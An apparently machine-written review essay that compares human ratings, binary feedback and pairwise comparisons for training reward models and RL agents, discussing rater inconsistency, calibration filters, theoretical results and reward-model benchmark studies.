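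Binary feedback was significantly more repeatable than scores when repeated scores had to match exactly or within one point. With a tolerance of two points, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.775), and after correction for guessing, the scores were more repeatable.

But a tolerance of two points is generous, because it counts a 4 and a 6 as agreement when a person choosing between good and bad might well have changed their answer. The correction also depends on how much of the scale people use. Someone who picks at random among the five levels from 4 to 8 will be within two points of their earlier score 76 per cent of the time, so 77.7 per cent is impressive only if people spread their scores widely. Binary feedback has the same problem, since someone who says "good" at random 80 per cent of the time will repeat their answer 68 per cent of the time.

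Inconsistency matters more when the clips are similar. If a person gives good movements about 9 and bad ones about 2, a two-point change does little harm. If most of their scores lie between 5 and 7, the same change can hide every real difference.

The group that rated clips as good or bad took 29 minutes 22 seconds, and the group that gave scores took 29 minutes 56 seconds, a difference of less than a fifth of a second per clip. Yu and colleagues infer that scoring took little extra effort, although these times include reading the instructions and any breaks.

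### Drift and differences between raters

People's standards also changed between the two showings. In the group that scored from 0 to 10, 41 of 45 people changed their average by more than half a point. In the binary group, 33 of 45 changed their share of "good" answers by more than 5 percentage points. The change in individual answers was statistically significant for 27 people in the scoring group and 15 in the binary group. Just over half of all participants became more generous.

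Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are more sensitive to changes in how people judge. This may be partly because the test can detect a smaller change with eleven levels than with two.

The same caution applies to differences between people. Yu and colleagues compared each person's answers with those of the 44 others in the same group and found significant differences in 84.4 per cent of cases for scores and 58.1 per cent for binary feedback. Everyone had watched the same clips, so these differences are miscalibration. They are common even with only two options, because one person may call a movement good that another calls bad.

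The researchers also measured how strongly each person's feedback correlated with three quantities a learning algorithm needs, calculated for the action in each clip: its long-term value, its rank among the available actions and its advantage. These correlations didn't differ significantly between scores and binary feedback (p = 0.97, 0.75 and 0.81).

This doesn't prove that the two kinds of feedback are equally good. With 45 people per group, a standard test would miss a true gap of half a standard deviation about a third of the time. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to set the largest gap they would consider negligible and then rule out anything larger.

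### Repeated ratings of text

People are also inconsistent when they score text. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets with 100-point scales in which some people rated the same item, or a very similar one, more than once.

In one of them, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, and three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7 per cent of the time. Fifteen points would be 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, so this result falls between the robot study's figures for one and two points. The paper also reports a higher rate of disagreement, in which 35.7 per cent of ratings were at least 15 points apart, but this includes four pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful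 than the other.

In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, ratings of near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 19.9 per cent of cases. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no real opinion. A shorter scale wouldn't solve this problem, because a person with no view about a greeting would still be choosing arbitrarily between good and bad.

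Short scales can make people more likely to repeat the same rating. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then showed them some pairs again after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. People repeated their exact rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases (67 to 79 per cent), depending on the kind of similarity. Guessing would give 20 per cent. But 24 cases are very few, and similarity may be easier to judge than quality.

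AI judges are also inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model gave the same judgement across all three runs in only 61.3 per cent of cases on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. It was much more consistent when judging summaries.

### Ratings and comparisons of translations

Unlike these studies, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested whether people are more consistent when they compare two items, using machine translations. An earlier attempt to improve an online shop's translations with 148,000 user ratings on a five-star scale had failed, and unreliable ratings were the suspected cause.

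In the new study, 16 students rated 800 English translations of German sentences on a five-point scale. Another 14 students saw the same translations in 400 pairs and picked the better translation in each pair or chose "no preference". A quarter of the items appeared twice. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

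| | Ratings | Ratings, standardised for each person | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Agreement with own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Agreement between people was similarly low with both methods. Individuals were more self-consistent when making comparisons, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.16), and the study had too few participants to reliably detect a real difference.

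The comparisons even had an advantage, because Kreutzer and colleagues had selected pairs of similar length whose quality differed widely according to an automatic measure. Answers to closer pairs would probably have been less consistent. Even so, people had trouble with pairs in which both translations contained errors. One person may always prefer the translation with better grammar while another always prefers the one that keeps more of the meaning, so each is consistent but they disagree with each other.

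Participants found comparisons slightly easier than ratings, scoring them 5.7 and 4.8 respectively on a scale where 10 meant very easy. People who gave ratings had trouble weighing different kinds of error against one another, and people who made comparisons had trouble choosing between similar translations.

The researchers then trained a translation system with each kind of feedback. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. But ratings also did better when a program supplied the feedback without human error, scoring 28.2 against 27.8 for comparisons. So the advantage in training doesn't show that people are more reliable when they give ratings.

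Comparisons became standard for language models anyway. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) points out that influential work on summarisation and language modelling had promoted them without evaluating how reliable they were.

### When ratings and rankings conflict

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that an answer with a higher rating often doesn't rank higher, so ratings and rankings can't both be accurate measures of the same thing. Thirteen crowdworkers rated chatbot answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared pairs of the same answers and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements for each item, then compared the two methods on 500 pairs.

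| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both methods give a tie | 13.3% |
| One method gives a tie and the other picks a winner | 45.0% |
| The methods favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

The two methods agreed on 40.6 per cent of pairs, which Bansal and colleagues describe as an inconsistency of about 60 per cent. In three quarters of the conflicts, one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner. When both methods picked a winner, they picked the same one about two times out of three. Overall agreement is still poor, because the methods would agree on 33 per cent of pairs by chance if the ratings were unrelated to the rankings and each method gave each result as often as it did here.

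It is less clear that the form of the question caused the conflicts, because different people gave the ratings and the rankings. People who ranked the same pairs also disagreed with one another. Bansal and colleagues report 62.7 per cent agreement among them, counting half a point when only one of the two judgements is a tie. By the same rule, the ratings and rankings agreed 63.1 per cent of the time (40.6 plus half of 45.0).

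The form of the question may still have some effect. The 62.7 per cent figure compares one person with a group of three, while the other figure compares two groups of three. Two groups should agree more because individual errors partly cancel out. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered both kinds of question and was consistent on only 42 per cent of pairs, so disagreement between people can't be the whole explanation.

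In another test, people saw two answers side by side and rated each on the same 1 to 7 scale used for separate ratings. The two methods gave conflicting orders in 58 per cent of 500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two answers together. They also found that answers with conflicting judgements tended to have similar ratings, which is consistent with many of the conflicts arising because the answers were close in quality.

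### When every rater has a different scale

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that a rater's scores can contain useful information beyond their order even when nobody knows how that rater uses the scale, contrary to what many researchers think. They assume that each rater $j$ has an unknown function $f_j$ that turns an item's true quality $x$ into a score $f_j(x)$. $f_j$ can stretch or squeeze the scale in any way, as long as better items get higher scores.

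Suppose answer A is better than answer B. A lenient rater would score them 9 and 7, and a strict rater would score them 4 and 3. A coin toss decides which rater scores A, and the other scores B. Neither rater compares the two answers, so a method that uses only rankings can only pick at random, which is right half the time. Picking the answer with the higher score is also right half the time, because the lenient rater always gives the higher score.

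The difference between the scores does help, however, because it is larger when the higher score belongs to the better answer. If the lenient rater gets A, the better answer, the scores are 9 and 3, a difference of 6. If the lenient rater gets B, the worse answer, the scores are 7 and 4, a difference of 3. This is true for any two raters in this setting, because giving A to the rater with the higher scores raises the higher score and lowers the other one.

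Nobody can tell from one pair of scores whether a difference is the larger or the smaller of the two possibilities. Wang and Shah therefore pick the answer with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(d)}{2}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the scores and $w$ is any function that increases with $d$ and stays between 0 and 1, such as $d/(1+d)$. In the example, this method picks A with probability 0.93 when the difference is 6 and with probability 0.125 when it is 3. On average it is right 52.7 per cent of the time.

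Wang and Shah prove that this method beats guessing for every possible pair of raters, and that no method without a random element can do so. Even with many raters per answer, comparing mean or median scores isn't guaranteed to beat guessing. They also extend their method to longer lists, where each rater scores two items. The extended method starts with the rankings, then uses the scores to order neighbouring items that the rankings leave undecided. If every true order is equally likely, it does better on average than any method that uses only the rankings.

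The gain can be very small, as in the example. If both raters use the scale in the same way, picking the higher score is always right, while the random method sometimes picks the worse answer. The main proofs also assume that each rater's function stays fixed, which doesn't fit the drift in the robot study. Wang and Shah were thinking of careful work, such as reviewing conference papers. They warn that in quick crowdsourced tasks, people's scores may not match their own rankings, and rankings are often faster to give.

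### Correcting the scores afterwards

Developers usually make stronger assumptions about how raters differ. When they standardise scores by subtracting each person's mean and dividing by their spread, they assume that raters differ only in how high and how widely they score. Standardising raised agreement between the translation raters from 0.23 to 0.28. It couldn't make individuals more consistent with themselves, because it changes all of a person's scores in the same way.

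The correction also needs enough ratings from each person. If someone's scores have a standard deviation of 2, their average over four ratings is typically off by one point, and over 100 ratings by 0.2. With few ratings, the correction can add more error than it removes. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a programme chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful". Paper reviewers score only a handful of papers each, far fewer than the thousands of answers a paid annotator may score.

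#### The STEADY filter

Yu and colleagues' filter, STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), instead treats each person's scores as two groups, one for behaviour they like and one for behaviour they dislike. It sorts the first 20 scores by whether each is above the person's average. It then adds each later score to whichever group makes the two further apart in Wasserstein distance, which is how far the scores in one group would have to move, on average, to match the other.

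Suppose a person's groups are 7, 8, 9 and 2, 3, 4. Adding a new 5 to the upper group makes the distance between the groups 4.25, while adding it to the lower group makes it 4.5. The second distance is larger, so STEADY treats this person's 5 as criticism. For a harsher person with groups of 5, 6, 7 and 0, 1, 2, it treats a 5 as praise. If a score could belong to either group, STEADY also moves the lowest score in the upper group down and the highest score in the lower group up to reduce the overlap.

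The reward is +1 or -1, depending on the group, multiplied by a weight:

$$\text{weight} = 1 \pm a + b$$

Here $a$ is the share of the score's own group that lies between the two groups' averages, and $b$ is the share that lies between the score and its own group's average. The sign is plus if the score is farther from the other group than its own group's average is, and minus if it is closer. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$, a farther score gets a weight of 1.8 and a closer one gets 0.8, so strong praise and strong criticism count for more.

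On the near side, however, the formula gives a score more weight the closer it is to the other group, from about 0.5 next to its own group's average to almost 1 near the other group's average. A measure of confidence should do the opposite, so the published formula may contain a misprint.

To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from -50 to 14. Agents trained on filtered scores earned 4.22 more on average than those trained on binary feedback, and 5.12 more than those trained on raw scores with the midpoint subtracted. Two simpler ways of turning scores into good or bad also did worse than the filter, by 4.99 when scores were split at the midpoint and by 6.07 when they were split at the person's recent average. All four differences were highly significant.

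Going by these figures, raw scores also did about 0.9 worse than binary feedback, so scores beat binary feedback in this experiment only when filtered. Yu and colleagues developed and tested the filter on the same 45 people's scores, in one simple task, and had no comparable filter for the binary feedback. They expect their filter to work with other tasks and algorithms, but haven't tested this.

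#### Dropping inconsistent raters

Developers can also remove people who contradict themselves. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the 8 most consistent of their 16 raters, agreement between people rose from 0.28 to 0.51. For comparisons, keeping the 5 most consistent of 14 people raised it from 0.24 to 0.39. But filtering also left fewer ratings to train on, and the translation system trained on them scored 28.1 on BLEU, the same as without filtering.

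Filtering out inconsistent raters can also change whose views count. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not just random error that averages out, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown whether this kind of filtering leads to better reward models. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be a side effect of the scale, since someone who gives nearly every prompt 100 will look both strict and consistent.

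### Helping people score consistently

Written descriptions of the levels are meant to prevent miscalibration. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A description can specify which meaning the developer wants. Repeated items wouldn't reveal these differences, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can still rate consistently.

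Describing a scale to raters doesn't remove all disagreement. Bansal and colleagues used a seven-point scale and told raters that 1 meant a useless or damaging answer and 7 meant one they couldn't improve. They also showed them solved examples. One person's rating still differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points. The instructions described only the two ends of the scale, so each rater had to decide what a 3 or a 5 meant. The study had no group without instructions, so it couldn't measure how much the instructions helped.

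Another approach is to show people examples they have already scored. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) built this into a system for training simulated robots. When a user scores a new trajectory from 0 to 10, the screen also shows four earlier trajectories with their scores. Two are closest to the new one in predicted return, and two are most similar in the path the robot took. The user can correct the old scores or skip the new trajectory.

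Showing users examples they have already scored changes the task from remembering what a 6 means to deciding whether the new trajectory is better or worse than an earlier 6. It could also help with drift, because people can see when their standards have changed. But the reward model helps choose the examples, so if it wrongly predicts a middling return, the user sees middling examples and may give a middling score. An early mistake can also spread to later scores if the user doesn't correct it.

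The system worked in a small test, in which users each gave about 300 scores to teach a robot to press a button. The paper mentions two users in one place and four in another. Every user saw the reference examples, so the test doesn't show whether the examples made the scores more consistent.

The training method also allows for some inconsistency. It turns scores into comparisons and gives each one a soft label that depends on the difference $g$ between the two scores:

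$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{2(g+2)^2}$$

A difference of 1 gives a label of 0.94, and a difference of 5 gives 0.99. The researchers say the label approaches 0.5 when the scores are similar, but with their settings it never falls below 0.875, so the method assigns quite high confidence even to tiny differences.

They tested it by adding random errors to a program's scores, with standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.9 points. The method did better than ordinary labels in both tasks with the smaller errors, but in only one with the larger errors. Real errors may be larger still. If errors are normally distributed, the agreement figures from the robot clips imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points per score, although judging one short movement may be harder than judging a whole trajectory.

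A more informative test would show some trajectories twice to each of two groups of users, one with reference examples and one without. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a few items in ordinary data collection too, so that developers can check their raters' consistency without repeating every judgement.

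## Which kind of feedback trains better systems

Inconsistent ratings may still train a system better than consistent comparisons, because each rating can carry more information and people may be able to give more of them in an hour. A developer with a fixed budget therefore needs to know how inconsistent ratings can be before comparisons work better.

### When comparing beats scoring

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) starts with an argument that seems to show comparisons can't beat scores. A researcher can convert scores into comparisons but not the reverse, and by a result in information theory called the data processing inequality, converting data never adds information.

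The argument assumes that people compare two things by privately scoring each one. Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks, each given to 100 people on a crowdsourcing site. Some people entered a number for each item, and others saw the items in pairs and picked the one they judged higher. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. For taglines and image relevance, which have no right answers, they counted disagreements between people.

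| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scores converted | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
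| Relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in every task. For distances between cities, the converted scores were barely better than guesses. But the conversion discards the size of the gap between two scores, which is the main advantage of scoring. The table therefore measures the noise in a single answer, but a developer cares about the estimate from combining many answers.

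Shah and colleagues study that estimate by giving each item a quality $w$ between $-B$ and $B$. A score for item A is $w_A$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A person comparing A with B picks A if $w_A - w_B$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ is above zero. This is the Thurstone model, which resembles Bradley-Terry but has normally distributed noise.

Suppose people give $n$ answers about $d$ items, spread evenly over the items or over all the pairs. The quantity of interest is the average squared error per item that the best possible method can guarantee in the worst case. When $n$ is large enough, it is

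$$\frac{d\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

for scores, and for comparisons it lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where $\kappa = p(1-p)$ and $p$ is the chance that an item of quality $B$ beats one of quality $-B$. If $p$ is close to 1, $\kappa$ is close to 0 and the upper limit becomes enormous, because further comparisons reveal little about the size of a gap when people nearly always pick the same winner.

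Both errors depend on $d$ and $n$ in the same way, so the number of items or answers doesn't affect the choice between scoring and comparing. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) likewise states the condition using only the two noise levels and $B$.

If $B = 1$ and $\sigma_o = 2$, the best item beats the worst 84 per cent of the time, and $\kappa$ is 0.13. Comparing is then certain to be better if $\sigma_c$ is above about 33, and scoring is certain to be better if it is below about 0.02. The theorem doesn't establish which is better between those values, a range that covers practically every real case. Even with the most favourable $\kappa$, 0.25, comparing is certain to be better only if scores are about nine times as noisy as comparisons.

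Shah and colleagues' practical advice is more useful than these limits. They suggest collecting a few ratings and comparisons of items whose true values are known, and choosing comparisons if their noise is low enough. When they fitted the two models to their own data, comparisons gave more accurate estimates in the tasks where comparison noise was low. Such a check is harder for chatbot answers, because nobody has a set of answers whose true quality is known.

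The researchers also fix the average quality at zero, so the model gives scores no credit for measuring absolute quality.

### Judgements, answers read or minutes

The theorem treats one score as equal to one comparison, but measuring feedback in other units can reverse its conclusion. Suppose two chatbot answers are close in quality, and a reader's impression of each has a standard deviation of 1. A score records that impression, while a comparison records only which of two impressions was higher.

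If people give $n$ scores, half for each answer, the estimated gap between the answers has a variance of $4/n$. With $n$ comparisons, the variance is about $\pi/n$, because the difference between two impressions has a variance of 2 and recording only the winner multiplies this by $\pi/2$.

| Budget | Error, scores with shared standards | Error, scores with different standards | Error, comparisons |
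|---|---|---|---|
| 100 judgements | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 100 answers read | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 minutes | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The last row uses White and colleagues' speeds for robot clips, 14 good-or-bad ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute.

If everyone has the same standards, comparisons do better per judgement, but scores do better per answer read and per minute. In the column for different standards, each score comes from a different person, and leniency varies between people with a standard deviation of 1. Comparisons then do better by all three measures, because a lenient person is lenient to both answers. Correcting the scores for leniency would bring the results closer to those in the first column.

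The times in Shah and colleagues' experiments also depend on whether they are measured per task or per answer. People who compared items finished every task sooner than people who scored them. But if each item appeared in only one pair, the people who compared gave half as many answers, and each comparison would have taken longer than a score in three of the seven tasks (taglines, circles and image relevance).

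When answers are long, it makes little sense to collect just one kind of feedback, because people spend most of their time reading. If someone needs a minute to read an answer and five seconds to make a judgment, rating two answers takes 130 seconds, comparing them takes 125, and doing both takes 135.

The cost of producing the items can matter too. Ten recordings of a robot provide ten ratings if each is rated once, but up to 45 different comparisons if they are judged in pairs. If clips are expensive to record and cheap to judge, a developer may prefer comparisons even though each one takes longer than a rating.

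White and colleagues gave people the same amount of time with each method, while Kharyal and colleagues gave R4 as many ratings as the competing methods had comparisons. A better result for ratings therefore shows an advantage for the same amount of human time in the first study, and for the same number of judgments in the second.

### The same answers, rated and compared

Most public datasets contain either ratings or comparisons, so a difference between reward models trained on the two kinds of dataset could come from the answers instead of the feedback. In 2024, Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference reduced this problem by adding comparisons to answers that already had ratings. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of feedback, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

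| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The best regression model beat the best model trained only on comparisons by 0.3 points on RewardBench, or roughly nine of its 2,985 pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the feedback doesn't matter much as long as the training method uses everything the annotators recorded, including the strength of each preference.

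The combined method first trains a model to predict helpfulness ratings, then continues training it on comparisons, using the scaled loss. Extrapolation pushes the model's weights further in the direction the second stage moved them.

The gain seems to come from information in the new comparisons that the ratings lack, not merely from a second round of training. When the researchers made the second-stage comparisons from the old ratings instead, the model scored 92.9, no better than the regression model it started from. Training on comparisons first and then on ratings didn't work either; that model scored 92.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in scale, since Bradley-Terry rewards can range from about -35 to 5, while the ratings range from 0 to 4.

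For the same reason, the combined method's predicted ratings no longer have an absolute meaning. With extrapolation, its rewards on RewardBench ranged from -33.5 to 2.7, and a reward of -15 was as likely to belong to the better answer as to the worse one.

Gaps of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence that one method is better. For each method, the researchers tested several saved versions of the model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. They also found 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark, and removing them lowered the combined model's score from 93.7 to 93.3. Annotators also compared the answers just after rating both, and people who only compare might read less carefully.

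### A large lead for regression

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, used the same Nvidia data and got a very different result. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the 40 models, with an average lead of 13 points across all 40.

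The obvious explanation is model size. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that regression depends less on the quality of the base model, and that the gap shrinks for stronger models until the two methods match at 70 billion parameters. Their own results don't show this trend:

| Size of base model | Number of models | Average lead for regression |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 12 | 5 points |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 17 points |
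| Over 6 billion | 21 | 16 points |

The lead is largest, at 28 points, for the biggest model. The gap is 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 16 for Gemma-2-9B, the two strong models said to have much smaller gaps. The lead could still disappear between 10 and 70 billion parameters, but the study has no models in that range.

The excluded pairs are another possible cause. Bradley-Terry training on simple wins and losses can't use pairs that annotators found indistinguishable, so the comparison data leave them out. Regression can still learn from both answers, because two ratings of 3 indicate that both are fairly good. This gives regression more data, but Wang and colleagues excluded the same pairs and found almost no difference between the methods. Excluded pairs don't always help, since their combined model's score fell by a point when they put back the 10 per cent of pairs on which annotators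 disagreed most.

The training schedule may matter more. The Bradley-Terry models made one pass through 6,766 pairs in batches of 64, or about 106 updates. The regression models made two passes through roughly 20,000 rated answers, or about 600 updates. More passes might not have helped the Bradley-Terry models, since Wang and colleagues found that they overfitted after one pass, but the smaller models may have needed more pairs.

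The regression models also had more information per answer, because each answer came with five ratings. They benefited from comparisons too, since Ahrabian and colleagues chose the weights for combining the five predictions by testing them on held-out comparisons.

Something also seems to have gone wrong with much of the Bradley-Terry training. Fourteen of the 40 models scored below 60, where guessing would give 50, and Ahrabian and colleagues report more overfitting and instability with this method. Their two 8-billion-parameter Llama models scored 61 and 69. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a Llama model of similar size on Nvidia's comparisons with the margin loss, and it scored 80. Their training differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that comparisons can train a much better small reward model than Ahrabian and colleagues obtained. Ahrabian and colleagues' study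 is good evidence that regression was easier to get working with this dataset, but weaker evidence that ratings are the better feedback.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Nvidia's annotators judged single answers, but a robot's behaviour extends over time, and people can also demonstrate or correct it. In their study of several feedback types, Metz and colleagues had a program generate six kinds of feedback for ten control tasks, including walking robots and motorway driving:

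| Feedback | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip |
| Comparison | The better of two clips |
| Demonstration | A clip of an expert agent |
| Correction | An expert's improved version of a clip |
| Description | A reward for a group of similar states and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

The clips lasted up to 50 steps and came from agents at different stages of training. The program rated clips by dividing the range of returns into ten equal parts. If returns ran from 0 to 100, a clip with a return of 57 got a 6. The comparisons used the same returns but left out pairs with almost equal returns. The researchers trained on ratings with a squared-error loss and on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model.

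With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Other types matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Metz and colleagues conclude that performance alone doesn't justify the usual preference for comparisons, but they don't say whether ratings or comparisons are better overall.

The success of descriptions would be hard to repeat with people giving the feedback. The program supplied the average true reward for each of 10,000 groups of states and actions, so the reward model didn't have to work out which steps of a clip earned the reward. A person would find it very hard to score thousands of combinations of joint angles and speeds. The ratings were idealised too, because they came from dividing the returns into equal parts and so were evenly spaced, which human ratings may not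 be.

The researchers then added random noise to the ratings, with a standard deviation of $10\beta$ points, while keeping scores between 1 and 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, a rating was typically off by about a point. For comparisons, they added noise to the underlying returns before picking the winner, so mistakes were most common when two clips had nearly equal returns. As the noise increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons became noticeably less accurate, while those trained on descriptions lost less accuracy.

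Combining all six types of feedback had mixed results. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of the six reward models, and also tried giving more weight to the more certain predictions. The combination matched the best single type for HalfCheetah, a running robot, but for Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse. In preliminary tests, a careful selection of types seemed to work better than using all six.

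Human data for such a study are scarce. Metz and colleagues note that *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting several kinds of human feedback, described five types but collected annotated data for only two. The ranking of all six types therefore depends on how realistic the simulated errors are.

### Accurate reward models and good policies

Training a chatbot is a harder test of a reward model than RewardBench, because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever gets the highest reward. Suppose one answer in 100 contains invented references, and a reward model gives those answers the highest scores but ranks all other pairs correctly. It would be right on about 98 per cent of random pairs. But if a system wrote 100 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, that answer would contain invented references 63 per cent of the time.

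Metz and colleagues found only a weak link between how closely the learned rewards matched the true ones and how well the agents performed in their control tasks. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones, but the agents trained on them did poorly. For Humanoid, the correlation was lower, but some agents came close to expert performance. Moderate noise in the feedback sometimes improved the final agent while making the reward model less accurate, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect the noise made training rely less on nearly equal pairs.

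The learning algorithm can also matter more than the feedback. Wang and colleagues trained two chatbots with the same reward model but different algorithms. The one trained with PPO scored 58.6 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, and the one trained with REINFORCE scored 85.0. If a study compared ratings with preferences but also changed the algorithm, readers could easily attribute a difference of this size to the feedback.

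Wang and colleagues didn't train chatbots from matched regression and Bradley-Terry reward models. They did compare real preferences with preferences made from ratings, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model:

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Pairs made from ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 |
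| Real comparisons | 40.4 | 52.8 |

Real comparisons worked better on both tests, although neither improved on the starting model's Arena-Hard score. This result is a reason not to convert ratings into pairs when real comparisons are available, but it doesn't show how a chatbot would have done with a reward model that predicted the ratings themselves.
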